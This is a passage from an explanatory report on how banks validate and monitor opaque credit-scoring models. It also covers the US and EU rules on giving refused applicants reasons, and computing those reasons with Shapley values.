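Validators use stress scenarios to test what the model predicts in conditions worse than any in its data. They might cut every applicant's income by a fifth, raise their debts and recompute the scores. Tree models can understate the risk in these tests. If no tree splits on the ratio of debt to income above 55 percent, the model treats ratios of 56 and 90 percent identically, so a severe scenario can look mild. A logistic regression would keep raising the predicted risk as the ratio climbs, though perhaps by the wrong amount. If the bank has loans from a real recession, scoring those is a better test than using hypothetical scenarios.

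The validator should also simulate broken data by blanking out each source in turn and making sure that something other than the model raises an alarm. XGBoost sends a missing value down a preset branch at each split, so if the credit bureau feed fails, the model keeps producing scores that look normal.

#### Changing one input at a time

In a sensitivity check, the validator changes one fact about an applicant and holds the others fixed. Here is an invented applicant with different numbers of missed payments:

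| Missed payments | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 6.0% |
| 2 | 5.2% |
| 3 | 9.4% |

Predicted risk shouldn't fall when an applicant goes from one missed payment to two. The validator can run the same check on all 20,000 test applicants and count how often it does. If it is common, the developers can refit the model with a monotonic constraint and see whether the AUC drops.

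The validator should also make changes to applicants' data that are too small to matter, such as rounding income to the nearest hundred dollars, and count how many decisions flip. The validator can do the same count after retraining the model with different random numbers, as D'Amour and colleagues did. If 3 percent of applicants get a different decision depending on the random numbers, the bank will have trouble defending those decisions.

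But sensitivity checks cannot cover every case. A scorecard with 20 inputs that take five values each has 100 point values, and a validator could read them all in a few hours. The boosting model can respond differently to each of the roughly 95 trillion combinations of those values. Sensitivity checks test only a sample of them, so they will probably find a widespread fault but miss a rare one. Some of the combinations they test are impossible, such as a 19-year-old with a 20-year-old credit card, and a strange prediction for that person may not matter.

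#### A simple model running alongside

The most useful check may be the cheapest, because the bank already has the scorecard and can keep running it. In the earlier example, each model approved the safest 16,000 of the 20,000 test applicants, with 480 defaults for the scorecard and 448 for the boosting model. Suppose they agreed on 15,000 of those approvals:

| Decision | Applicants | Defaults | Default rate |
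|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 15,000 | 388 | 2.6% |
| Only the scorecard approves | 1,000 | 92 | 9.2% |
| Only the boosting model approves | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% |
| Both refuse | 3,000 | 460 | 15.3% |

The boosting model's entire advantage of 32 defaults comes from the 2,000 applicants on whom the models disagree. Although the validator can't interpret the boosting model, they can read a few hundred of those applicants' files and look for what they have in common. If the applicants whom only the boosting model approves are mostly customers of one broker, the gain may come from a shortcut. If they mostly have short credit histories and steady bank balances, the gain is more believable.

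This comparison gets harder once the boosting model makes the decisions, because the bank then refuses the people whom only the scorecard would have approved and never finds out how many would have defaulted. If the bank has an additive model, it would be a better comparison than the old scorecard. Its AUC was only 0.004 lower than the boosting model's, so any disagreement between the two would be more informative.

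#### Limits on use

The validator will still have doubts after all these tests, but the bank can limit its losses in case they prove justified. It could let the boosting model decide only one application in ten at first, cap the size of the loans, or refer applicants to a loan officer if they are unlike any in the data used to build the model. SR 26-2 mentions limits on use as a suitable control when a bank has to use a model before validation is complete.

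If a hidden fault in the boosting model doubled the default rate from 2.8 to 5.6 percent, the bank would have 1,680 extra defaults across 60,000 loans a year, costing about $10 million at $6,000 each. If the model handled only a tenth of the loans during a trial year, the loss would be about $1 million. The bank would give up most of the $720,000 saving that year, which seems a fair price for avoiding a loss that could equal 14 years of savings.

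#### Models from a vendor

Many banks buy their credit models, and the vendor may keep the formula secret. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) acknowledges that a bank may not receive the code or data, but says that its principles, including validation, still apply. Sound practice includes understanding the vendor's design and development data, and checking the model's results over time.

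Every test that uses only inputs and outputs works on a vendor's model, provided the vendor agrees to score the bank's past applications and altered copies of them. The bank can't retrain the model without one region's data or with a new random seed, so it has to ask the vendor to do that. The bank should get the right to request this scoring and retraining before it signs the contract. The rules on vendors may change. The agencies proposed new guidance on third-party risk in September 2026, and they were still taking comments in November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

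### Monitoring the scores

Once the model is live, the bank knows each applicant's score immediately but won't know for months who defaults. The usual early check is the population stability index (PSI), which compares today's scores with those from when the bank built the model. The bank divides the scores into bands and computes

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the share of applicants in band i when the bank built the model and aᵢ is the share now. Suppose the mix of low, medium and high risk moves from 30/40/30 percent to 20/40/40 percent:

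| Band | At building (e) | Now (a) | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.405 | 0.0405 |
| Medium risk | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High risk | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.288 | 0.0288 |

The index is about 0.07. By convention, banks treat anything under 0.1 as stable, investigate between 0.1 and 0.25, and regard more than 0.25 as a major change, so this one-third increase in high-risk applicants would not prompt an investigation. If the three bands default at rates of 1, 4 and 10 percent, the expected default rate among applicants has risen from 4.9 to 5.8 percent, an increase most lenders would want to know about.

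The index also ignores direction. Had the mix improved to 40/40/20 percent, it would have been exactly the same.

The thresholds are rules of thumb that don't adjust for the number of applicants. The invented bank gets about 6,250 applications a month, and with three bands, chance alone would produce an average index of roughly 0.0004. A reading of 0.07 is therefore certainly a real change, even though by convention it would be ignored. A lender with 100 applications a month and ten bands would average about 0.09 even if nothing had changed, so it would often get false alarms.

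For an opaque model, the bank should compute the index for every input as well as for the score. Incomes and debts might both rise and leave the scores unchanged, and nobody can tell from the boosting model's trees how it will treat the new combination.

### What the index can't detect

The PSI uses no information about who defaults, so it can't register a change in the link between the inputs and default. In this invented case, the same share of applicants falls into each band in both years, and the index is zero:

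| Band | Share of applicants | Default rate, first year | Default rate, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 30% | 1% | 3% |
| Medium risk | 40% | 4% | 4% |
| High risk | 30% | 10% | 8% |
| All | 100% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

The overall default rate hasn't changed either, so checking average calibration would also reveal nothing wrong. But the model has become much worse at separating borrowers who repay from those who default. Its AUC, calculated from the three bands, has dropped from 0.70 to 0.61. This is concept drift, and the bank can only find it by comparing predictions with outcomes in each band.

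If the bank counts a loan as a default when it goes 90 days overdue within 12 months, it will not have full results for loans made in January 2027 until the end of January 2028. Even then, one month's results may not be enough to reveal a problem. The bank makes 5,000 loans a month and expects 140 defaults from them, but chance alone could produce anything from about 117 to 163, so a 10 percent rise, to 154, would not stand out. Over a quarter, the bank expects 420 defaults, with a range of about 380 to 460, so a 10 percent rise, to 462, is just outside the range. By the time the bank has a full quarter of results, it has used the faulty model for 15 months and made 75,000 loans with it.

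Banks shorten the wait by watching for early signs of trouble, such as borrowers who miss their first payment or are 30 days late within three months. These signs can mislead. In 2020, for example, payment pauses kept many struggling borrowers from being recorded as late.

Running the scorecard alongside the boosting model helps here too. If the two models disagreed on 10 percent of test applicants and now disagree on 16 percent, something has changed, and the bank can see this within weeks. Once outcomes arrive, comparing the models on the same loans is also more sensitive than following one AUC over time. With a quarter's 420 defaults, the boosting model's own AUC is uncertain by about ±0.027, but its lead over the scorecard is uncertain by only about ±0.012, which is just precise enough to detect that a lead of 0.015 has gone.

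Once the bank uses the boosting model to decide who gets a loan, the results will leave out the applicants the model correctly rejected, so its lead will look smaller than it is. This is the reverse of the problem the bank had when it first tested the models. Before launch, the bank should work out how large a lead to expect among approved borrowers only, and compare later results with that figure.

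### When to withdraw the model

SR 26-2 says that a bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild a model that no longer performs as expected, but leaves the thresholds for doing so to the bank. It's best to set them before launch, because afterwards the developers will have a reputation to defend and the business will be used to the extra profit, so both will find reasons to put off changing the model.

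These triggers would be reasonable for the invented bank:

| What the bank finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| A data feed fails, or an input changes its meaning | Suspend the model until it passes its tests on correct data |
| The model relies on information that the bank won't have, or may not use, when it decides | Withdraw the model and rebuild it |
| A vendor has changed the model without notice | Suspend it until the validator has tested the new version |
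| The PSI exceeds 0.25 | Stop automatic decisions for the new kind of applicant and investigate |
| Defaults are outside the expected range for a quarter, but the ranking holds | Recalibrate, and withdraw the model if the next quarter is also out of range |
| The lead over the benchmark is below the approved minimum for two quarters | Withdraw the model |
| The bank can't give refused applicants accurate reasons | Suspend the model for refusals |

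The bank can act on the first four before anyone has defaulted. The last is a legal matter as much as a statistical one.

A bank has good reason to act faster when an opaque model starts failing than when a scorecard does. With a scorecard, an analyst can often find the item responsible, such as points for a low card balance that brokers have learned to exploit, and remove it within days. With the boosting model, the analyst might find the same cause but couldn't be sure how many trees depend on it or in which combinations.

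The cost of a false alarm is modest. Going back to the scorecard for a quarter would forfeit about $180,000 of the expected saving. If the bank could instead use an additive model that closes half the gap in defaults, it would forfeit about $90,000.

This assumes that the fallback works. The scorecard and the boosting model draw on the same credit bureau, so a fault in the bureau's data would affect both, and a scorecard that nobody has recalibrated for three years may do worse than the model it replaces. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that, for more consequential uses, the OCC's November framework suggests banks document and test how they would suspend a system and carry on without it. The OCC wrote the framework mainly for generative and agentic systems, but this advice suits a boosting model just as well. The bank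 could switch to the scorecard for one day every few months to check that it still can.

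## What lenders must tell a refused applicant

The invented bank planned to suspend its boosting model for refusals if it could not give applicants accurate reasons. A bank that makes 60,000 loans a year and accepts four-fifths of its applicants refuses 15,000 people. US law entitles each of them to the main reasons for the refusal. EU law also gives refused applicants a right to an explanation, though they usually have to ask for it.

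### What the reasons are for

Suppose the bank refuses a woman because her credit file includes an unpaid loan that belongs to someone with a similar name. If the refusal letter mentions an unpaid loan, she can have the file corrected and apply again. If the loan really is hers, she knows what to repay before she next applies. If the letter gives only her score, she has to guess why the bank refused her.

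Telling applicants why they were refused can also expose discrimination, which was a large part of why Congress required it. Congress added the requirement in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules under the act, recounts the history in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The Senate committee expected the reasons to help applicants correct wrong or incomplete information that a lender had acted on. Appeals courts later added that lenders who must explain refusals are less likely to discriminate.

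These purposes require different information in the letter. To correct an error, an applicant only has to know which fact the lender relied on. To improve her chances, she also needs to know how much would have to change. A single letter seldom reveals discrimination, because "length of employment" looks the same whether or not the lender applies it evenly. Detecting discrimination requires comparing many applicants, which a regulator with the lender's data can do better than one applicant can.

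### Does an accurate lender owe anyone an explanation?

Vredenburgh (2021) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people have a right to explanations of the rules used to decide about them and of how those rules produced the result. She bases this right on people's strong interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means being able to put their case to whoever decides about them and to adjust their behaviour to the rules. This interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't choose to avoid. Opacity threatens it, and people can protect it only if they can get these explanations, which she thinks can be given without too great a burden. Her argument doesn't depend on the system being inaccurate, so it still applies if a lender replies that its accurate model treats applicants about as well as anyone can and that they therefore have no further claim on it.

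Even the more accurate model, boosting, would refuse many applicants who would repay, so accuracy doesn't settle the matter. Of the 4,000 test applicants it would refuse at the invented bank, 552 defaulted and 3,448 (86 percent) repaid. Many of those who repaid might have had useful information to give the bank.

The premise about how much is lost by using the less accurate model is probably the easiest to dispute, because the loss depends on the case. The bank would give up roughly $360,000 a year by using the additive model instead of the boosting model, whereas in a hospital, using the less accurate model might lead to deaths.

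Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one. They distinguish several meanings of "a right to an explanation", including a right to have a particular bureaucratic decision explained. They accept that explanations sometimes matter, but think a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

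A right to reasons matters most to refused applicants who want to improve their chances. An applicant can find a wrong loan on her file by reading it, without learning anything about the lender's model, and a regulator can look for discrimination by comparing approval rates. But if her file has 40 entries, neither check will tell her which ones counted against her.

The dispute is about a moral right. Even if Karlan and Kugelberg are correct, a legislature can still require lenders to give reasons because reasons are useful, which is roughly what Congress did.

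### The American refusal letter

Regulation B, which the CFPB uses to implement ECOA, sets out the duty to give reasons in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. A lender must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons in writing or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. In the second case, she has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer.

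The duty covers every adverse action, including turning down a new loan, closing an account, or refusing to raise a credit limit. A business applicant with more than $1 million in annual revenue gets written reasons only if it asks for them. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give its reasons orally.

The lender must give the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to say that the applicant didn't meet the lender's internal standards or that she "failed to achieve a qualifying score". Both are true of almost everyone a scoring system refuses, so neither gives her anything she can act on.

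In its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB sets no required number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. A list of 15 would make it hard to see which ones mattered. This advice suits a scorecard with ten items better than a model with hundreds of inputs. In such a model, the four largest factors may account for only a small part of a low score, so an accurate letter can still leave out most of what lowered it.

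The reasons must also describe factors the lender scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one even if it is embarrassing or hard to explain. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender has to name it. Many lenders score applications first and then send some to a loan officer. If an applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If the officer refuses an applicant with a borderline score, they must come from both the score and the officer's review. The invented bank would need to record the stage at which each applicant was refused if it referred unusual applicants to an officer during a trial.

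A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must still disclose a factor such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

This is a big concession to lenders with opaque models, who have to know which factors led to a refusal but not why those factors predict default. It matters less with a scorecard, since most people can guess that living longer at one address helps. A boosting model might penalise an applicant for having too few credit cards or too many, depending on her other details. A letter that lists only "number of credit cards" could lead her to open a card when she should have closed one.

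Lenders can use the sample letters in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. One letter has a checklist of 23 common reasons, with a space for others. A lender can't just tick the closest item if the real reason isn't listed. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

### Choosing the reasons

Regulation B doesn't prescribe one method for picking reasons from a scoring system. The official interpretation describes two, both of which compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. The lender can use the average of applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or the average of all applicants. Here is an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 275, and an applicant who scored 175:

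| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 95 | 35 | 120 | 60 |
| Card balances | 40 | 80 | 40 | 85 | 45 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 50 | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Recent credit applications | 25 | 40 | 15 | 45 | 20 |
| Years at address | 20 | 15 | −5 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 175 | 280 | 105 | 350 | 175 |

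The applicant lost the most points on card balances and payment history when compared with people who just passed, but on payment history and length of credit history when compared with all applicants. So even a scorecard that anyone can check by hand has no single correct list of reasons, and two honest lenders could rank them differently. Here the bank could list all four factors on which she fell short, but that would be harder with a model that has 40 inputs.

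Neither method shows the applicant how much she would have to change to be approved. If her card balances matched the average for people who just passed, she would gain 40 points and still be 60 short. The American letter is fairly good for finding errors but much weaker as advice on how to qualify.

Both methods need a separate number of points for each factor, which a boosting model doesn't have. The CFPB also accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to either of them. A lender with an opaque model has to rely on that allowance and use a post-hoc method that splits the score among the inputs.

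### The separate credit score disclosure

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when a lender uses information from a credit bureau. The lender has to name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of her report and dispute mistakes in it. The woman with the wrong loan on her file can then find the error and dispute it.

If the lender used a credit score, it also has to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it. It may list a fifth if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) quotes the statute's definition of key factors, which requires them to be listed in order of their effect on the score. FCRA's notice rules apply to anyone who acts against a person because of a consumer report, including landlords, employers and insurers.

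The key factors behind the bureau's score can differ from the reasons for the lender's decision, which are what ECOA requires. Suppose an applicant's credit score is low mainly because of high card balances, but the bank refuses her because the loan is too large for her income. The bank has to tell her about both the balances and the loan size. It can't give the bureau's factors as its own reasons. Nor can it say only that it consulted a credit report, since that doesn't tell her what in the report mattered.

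### The withdrawn circulars on complex algorithms

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB applied these rules to opaque models and concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. The lender can't use as a defense that its technology is too complicated to understand.

In a footnote, the Bureau pointed out that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so the lender must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". On that view, a lender that uses a reputable explanation program and lists four plausible reasons in every letter could still break the law if it cannot check the program's accuracy.

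The 2023 circular was about vague reasons. If a model refuses someone because of her profession, the CFPB wrote, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate, even if the lender thinks profession matters because it predicts income. If a card issuer cuts a customer's limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too broad, and the issuer would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or goods. This is awkward for lenders that use unusual data, because the true reason may sound absurd or offensive.

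The Bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). According to the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, they were among 67 documents the Bureau withdrew that day because it now opposed issuing guidance that adds to companies' burdens (NCLC, 2025). The Bureau also planned to reduce its own enforcement. It did not criticize either circular's conclusions, and it left open reissuing some guidance after a review.

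ECOA, Regulation B and the official interpretation all stayed in force. The circulars had never bound lenders, since they only explained how the Bureau read the existing rules. Most of what they required is also in the official interpretation, including that lenders must give reasons that accurately describe the factors they scored and may not simply check the closest reason listed on a form.

The footnote on post-hoc explanations, by contrast, is a sensible inference from the word "accurately", but no rule specifies how a lender must test its explanations or how accurate they must be. A court could adopt the Bureau's old reasoning or require less. Lenders have the same duty as before but now have less guidance on how to meet it.

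### The 2026 rule on discrimination

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule that removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately hurts a protected group, even if no one intended it. Under the old text, such a practice could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't meet as well in a less harmful way. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress from its audit office, gives the effective date as July 21, 2026.

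Neutral criteria can still be unlawful under the new text if a lender designs or applies them as stand-ins for a protected characteristic, intending to favour or disadvantage people. This test is much easier for an opaque model to pass, because a boosting model may well disadvantage one group without anyone having meant it to.

The rule did not change the notice duty. The Bureau's summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*, lists changes to disparate impact, to the ban on discouraging applicants and to special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, but none to refusal letters. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) also lists section 1002.9 among the unchanged parts. It fiercely criticises the rule, so NCLC would have had every reason to report a weaker notice duty.

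A separate rule of May 1, 2026 removed reasons for denial from the data that lenders report to the government on small-business loans. It didn't change what lenders have to tell the applicant.

The April rule makes the letters less useful for fighting discrimination. Suppose a letter reveals that a lender counted the average default rate at an applicant's college. If that factor mostly hurts Black applicants, they could once have challenged it under Regulation B without proving that the lender intended to discriminate. Now they would have to persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the statute, or use another law. The Fair Housing Act still allows such claims for mortgages, and so do some state laws for other loans. Steptoe, a law firm, advises lenders that their legal risk has shifted towards state enforcement and private lawsuits. The rule may not last. The National Fair Housing Alliance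 has sued to have it struck down, though it didn't ask the court to suspend it in the meantime.

### False reasons at a student lender

Massachusetts had already shown how a state could enforce the federal notice duty. In July 2025 its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The settlement covers several alleged violations, including inaccurate refusal letters. Earnest denied all of them, and the case never went to trial.

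The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* describes how Earnest's refusal letters allegedly came to give wrong reasons. Employees who refused an application by hand picked up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out some of the education factors that Earnest's models used, including the default rate at the applicant's college. If the real reason wasn't on the menu, the employee chose another one.

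The attorney general also alleged that the college default rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The menu could therefore have hidden the factor applicants had most reason to challenge.

This failure had little to do with the model's complexity. Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard, with factors and weights chosen by people. An interpretable model lets a lender see the true reasons for a refusal, but the lender still has to put them in the letter.

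Another alleged failure is closer to the problem with opaque models. Earnest allegedly used a separate model to generate reasons for refusals. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, the company asked an employee to work out the basis for the underwriting model's refusal, without showing the employee how the model had produced it.

The settlement requires Earnest to have a way to check the accuracy of each reason in every letter, which is stricter than checking a sample or an average. It also requires "methods to ensure the use of interpretable models for credit underwriting". That requirement goes beyond Regulation B, but it binds only Earnest, and the document doesn't define "interpretable". Earnest could presumably use an additive model, but it is unclear whether it could use a boosting model with a few dozen shallow trees.

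### What EU law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers lending decisions through its rules on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

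Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers have disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have since settled much of that disagreement.

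#### The SCHUFA ruling

In the first case, decided in December 2023, a bank had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined how it worked, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

The court disagreed, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the lender usually can't explain a score it bought, and the bureau could explain it but would have no duty to.

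The ruling also limits a lender's ability to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on the decision. A loan officer's signature makes little difference if the officer nearly always follows the score. The court left it to German judges to decide whether a national law on scoring could justify SCHUFA's practice, but it expressed serious doubts about that law.

#### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

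In February 2025 the court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had judged her not creditworthy enough. She asked how it had reached that result but received too little information to understand the assessment.

The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The court suggested that the company could explain to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

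SCHUFA's new published score does well by this standard because applicants can see what would change it. Publishing a boosting model's 500 trees wouldn't help them, but a lender with such a model could tell an applicant that she would have passed with €2,000 less card debt, provided it had checked this by rerunning the model with the lower figure. The EU ruling therefore points towards advice that the American letter leaves out, and a lender can give that advice even if its model is opaque.

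Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court ruled that a company making this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. National law can't automatically rule out an explanation whenever a trade secret is involved. A vendor that sells scores to a bank can therefore no longer refuse to explain them simply by calling the formula confidential.

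The EU has since added a rule for lenders. Under its revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, a consumer whom a lender has assessed automatically can ask for human intervention, including a clear explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision. The lender must also tell a refused consumer about the right to a human assessment, so she no longer has to know the GDPR to learn that she can object.

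### The AI Act and its moving date

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Lenders may still use high-risk systems, but the developer has to manage risks, document the system, and make it transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output and use it properly. The lender has to assign competent people to oversee the system.

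Article 86 gives an applicant a right to an explanation when a lender bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision seriously affects her. The lender must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions that a person made with the system's help. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it will probably be used mainly for those decisions.

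The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on an amendment in the Digital Omnibus package that moves the date for credit scoring to December 2, 2027.

The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The postponement covers the chapter that classifies systems as high-risk and sets the duties for them, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. Since the right exists only for high-risk systems, it probably has no practical effect on credit decisions until December 2027 either. But an applicant refused in late 2026 could argue that it already applies, and a lender that can explain its decisions under the GDPR would lose little by answering her.

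### Opaque models or opaque refusals?

The American rules require a lender to give refused applicants the true reasons, but it can keep the formula secret from them. Regulation B has no list of permitted models, and a lender can approve loans with a model that nobody understands, because it doesn't have to give reasons for an approval.

In practice, this comes close to a ban on some models. If a lender can't establish which factors led to a refusal, it can't lawfully use the model to refuse anyone. A tabular foundation model such as TabPFN-3 is a hard case, because it weighs past borrowers by how closely they resemble the applicant. "You resemble people who defaulted" is not a factor in her application, and it would probably be no more acceptable as a reason than "you failed to achieve a qualifying score". The lender would have to find out which facts about her led the network to treat her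 as similar to those borrowers.

A bank probably couldn't take its reasons from the scorecard alone, even if it used the boosting model only to reconsider applicants who failed the scorecard. Everyone it refused would have failed both models, and the official interpretation ties the reasons to whichever part of the system the applicant failed.

Under the GDPR, a lender that refuses applicants automatically must qualify for one of the exceptions in Article 22, whether it uses a 12-item scorecard or a boosting model. If it qualifies, it can use any model but must give the applicant an intelligible explanation of the result. An opaque model makes that explanation harder to produce and defend.

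The AI Act comes closer to regulating the model itself, because its transparency duty covers how the developer builds the system as well as what the lender tells an applicant afterwards. But it doesn't prohibit gradient boosting or neural networks for credit. It is unclear how transparent such a model has to be, and lenders may not get a firm answer until regulators start enforcing the duty.

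## Computing reasons for an opaque model's decisions

To work out which facts lowered a refused applicant's score in a boosting model, lenders usually extend the arithmetic they already use for scorecards.

### Points lost on a scorecard

A scorecard's reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest short of a benchmark. The official interpretation of Regulation B uses averages, but the benchmark can also be the most points anyone can earn. Here is an invented applicant:

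| Factor | Applicant | Maximum | Lost against maximum | Average | Lost against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 80 | 60 | 35 | 15 |
| Card use | 40 | 90 | 50 | 65 | 25 |
| Payment history | 80 | 120 | 40 | 110 | 30 |
| Total | 140 | 290 | 150 | 210 | 70 |

When her points are compared with the maximum, her short credit history is the main reason and her payment history comes last, but comparing them with the average reverses the order. Few people earn all 80 points for a long credit history, so her points for it are far below the maximum but not far below a typical applicant's. A US lender that preferred the maximum would have to show that it gives much the same reasons as an average, which it doesn't in this case.

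The same subtraction doesn't work for a boosting model. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, give the example of someone using 85 percent of her credit limit. A scorecard treats this the same whether her credit file is 15 years old with no missed payments or two years old with several recent ones. A boosting model may treat the two cases differently. Nair, Feng and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, write that finding the reasons for a decision is straightforward in an additive model but not when factors interact, even in a linear model.

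### Splitting a joint penalty

Suppose a model takes 40 points off an applicant's score if she has both high card use and a recent missed payment, but takes nothing off if she has only one of them. For an applicant with both, the lender has to decide how many of the 40 points to attribute to her card use.

The usual method is to compute Shapley values, which come from game theory. The lender starts from some other applicant, called the baseline, and changes that person's facts into the refused applicant's facts one at a time. Each factor gets the change in score that occurs at its turn. Because this depends on the order, the lender averages over every possible order. For factor i out of n factors, the formula is

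φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of factors other than i. v(S) is the number of points lost by someone with the refused applicant's values for the factors in S and the baseline's values for the rest. |S| is the number of factors in S, and the fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

With a baseline applicant who has neither problem, there are two orders:

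| Order | Points for card use | Points for missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Change card use, then missed payment | 0 | 40 |
| Change missed payment, then card use | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 20 | 20 |

A different baseline applicant might have low card use but a missed payment. The missed payment then contributes nothing, because both applicants have one. Changing card use lowers the score by 40 points in either order, so card use accounts for all 40.

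Both answers are arithmetically correct. If the refused applicant also lost 30 points for a short credit history, the main reason for her refusal would be that short history with one baseline and card use with the other, so what the lender tells her would depend on the choice of baseline.

The contributions always add up to the difference in score between the applicant and the baseline. This is a check on the computation, but it holds for any baseline, so it can't be used to judge whether the lender chose a sensible one. The number of model runs doubles with each added input or group of inputs. Six groups need 64 runs for each baseline, and 20 separate inputs would need more than a million. Lenders therefore use software with faster methods, most often a package called SHAP.

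### Choosing the baseline

Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much the baseline matters, using simulated credit records for which they knew the true formula for default. They compared each declined applicant with 50 applicants who had barely passed, chosen either at random or by similarity to the declined applicant, as measured by the boosting model's trees. Changing how they chose the 50 changed the main reason for 32 percent of declined applicants. When they kept the same 50 and replaced the boosting model with the true formula, the main reason changed for only about 7 percent.

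They describe one applicant, whom they chose because the change was unusually large. She used 53 percent of her card limit and had an account more than 90 days overdue. The contributions are on the scale of z, the total that a model converts into a probability:

| | Random near-passers | Similar near-passers |
|---|---|---|
| Their average card use | 53% | 27% |
| Share with an account at least 30 days overdue | 54% | 100% |
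| Contribution of her late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of her card debt | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Total difference in z | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random group used their cards as heavily as she did, so card debt couldn't explain why they passed and she didn't. Everyone in the similar group had paid late too, so more of the difference fell on her card debt. (Late payments can contribute more than the total because other facts counted in her favour.)

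*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues for a baseline close to the approval line. A refusal letter should explain why the lender refused someone it might have approved, and one of the two official methods also compares the applicant with people who just passed. Nair and colleagues' method allows such a baseline, though their own example uses a stronger applicant, at a favourable 75th percentile on every input. Choosing a baseline close to the line is sensible but doesn't go far enough, because both groups in the simulation were close to the line and a third of applicants still got different main reasons depending on which group was used.

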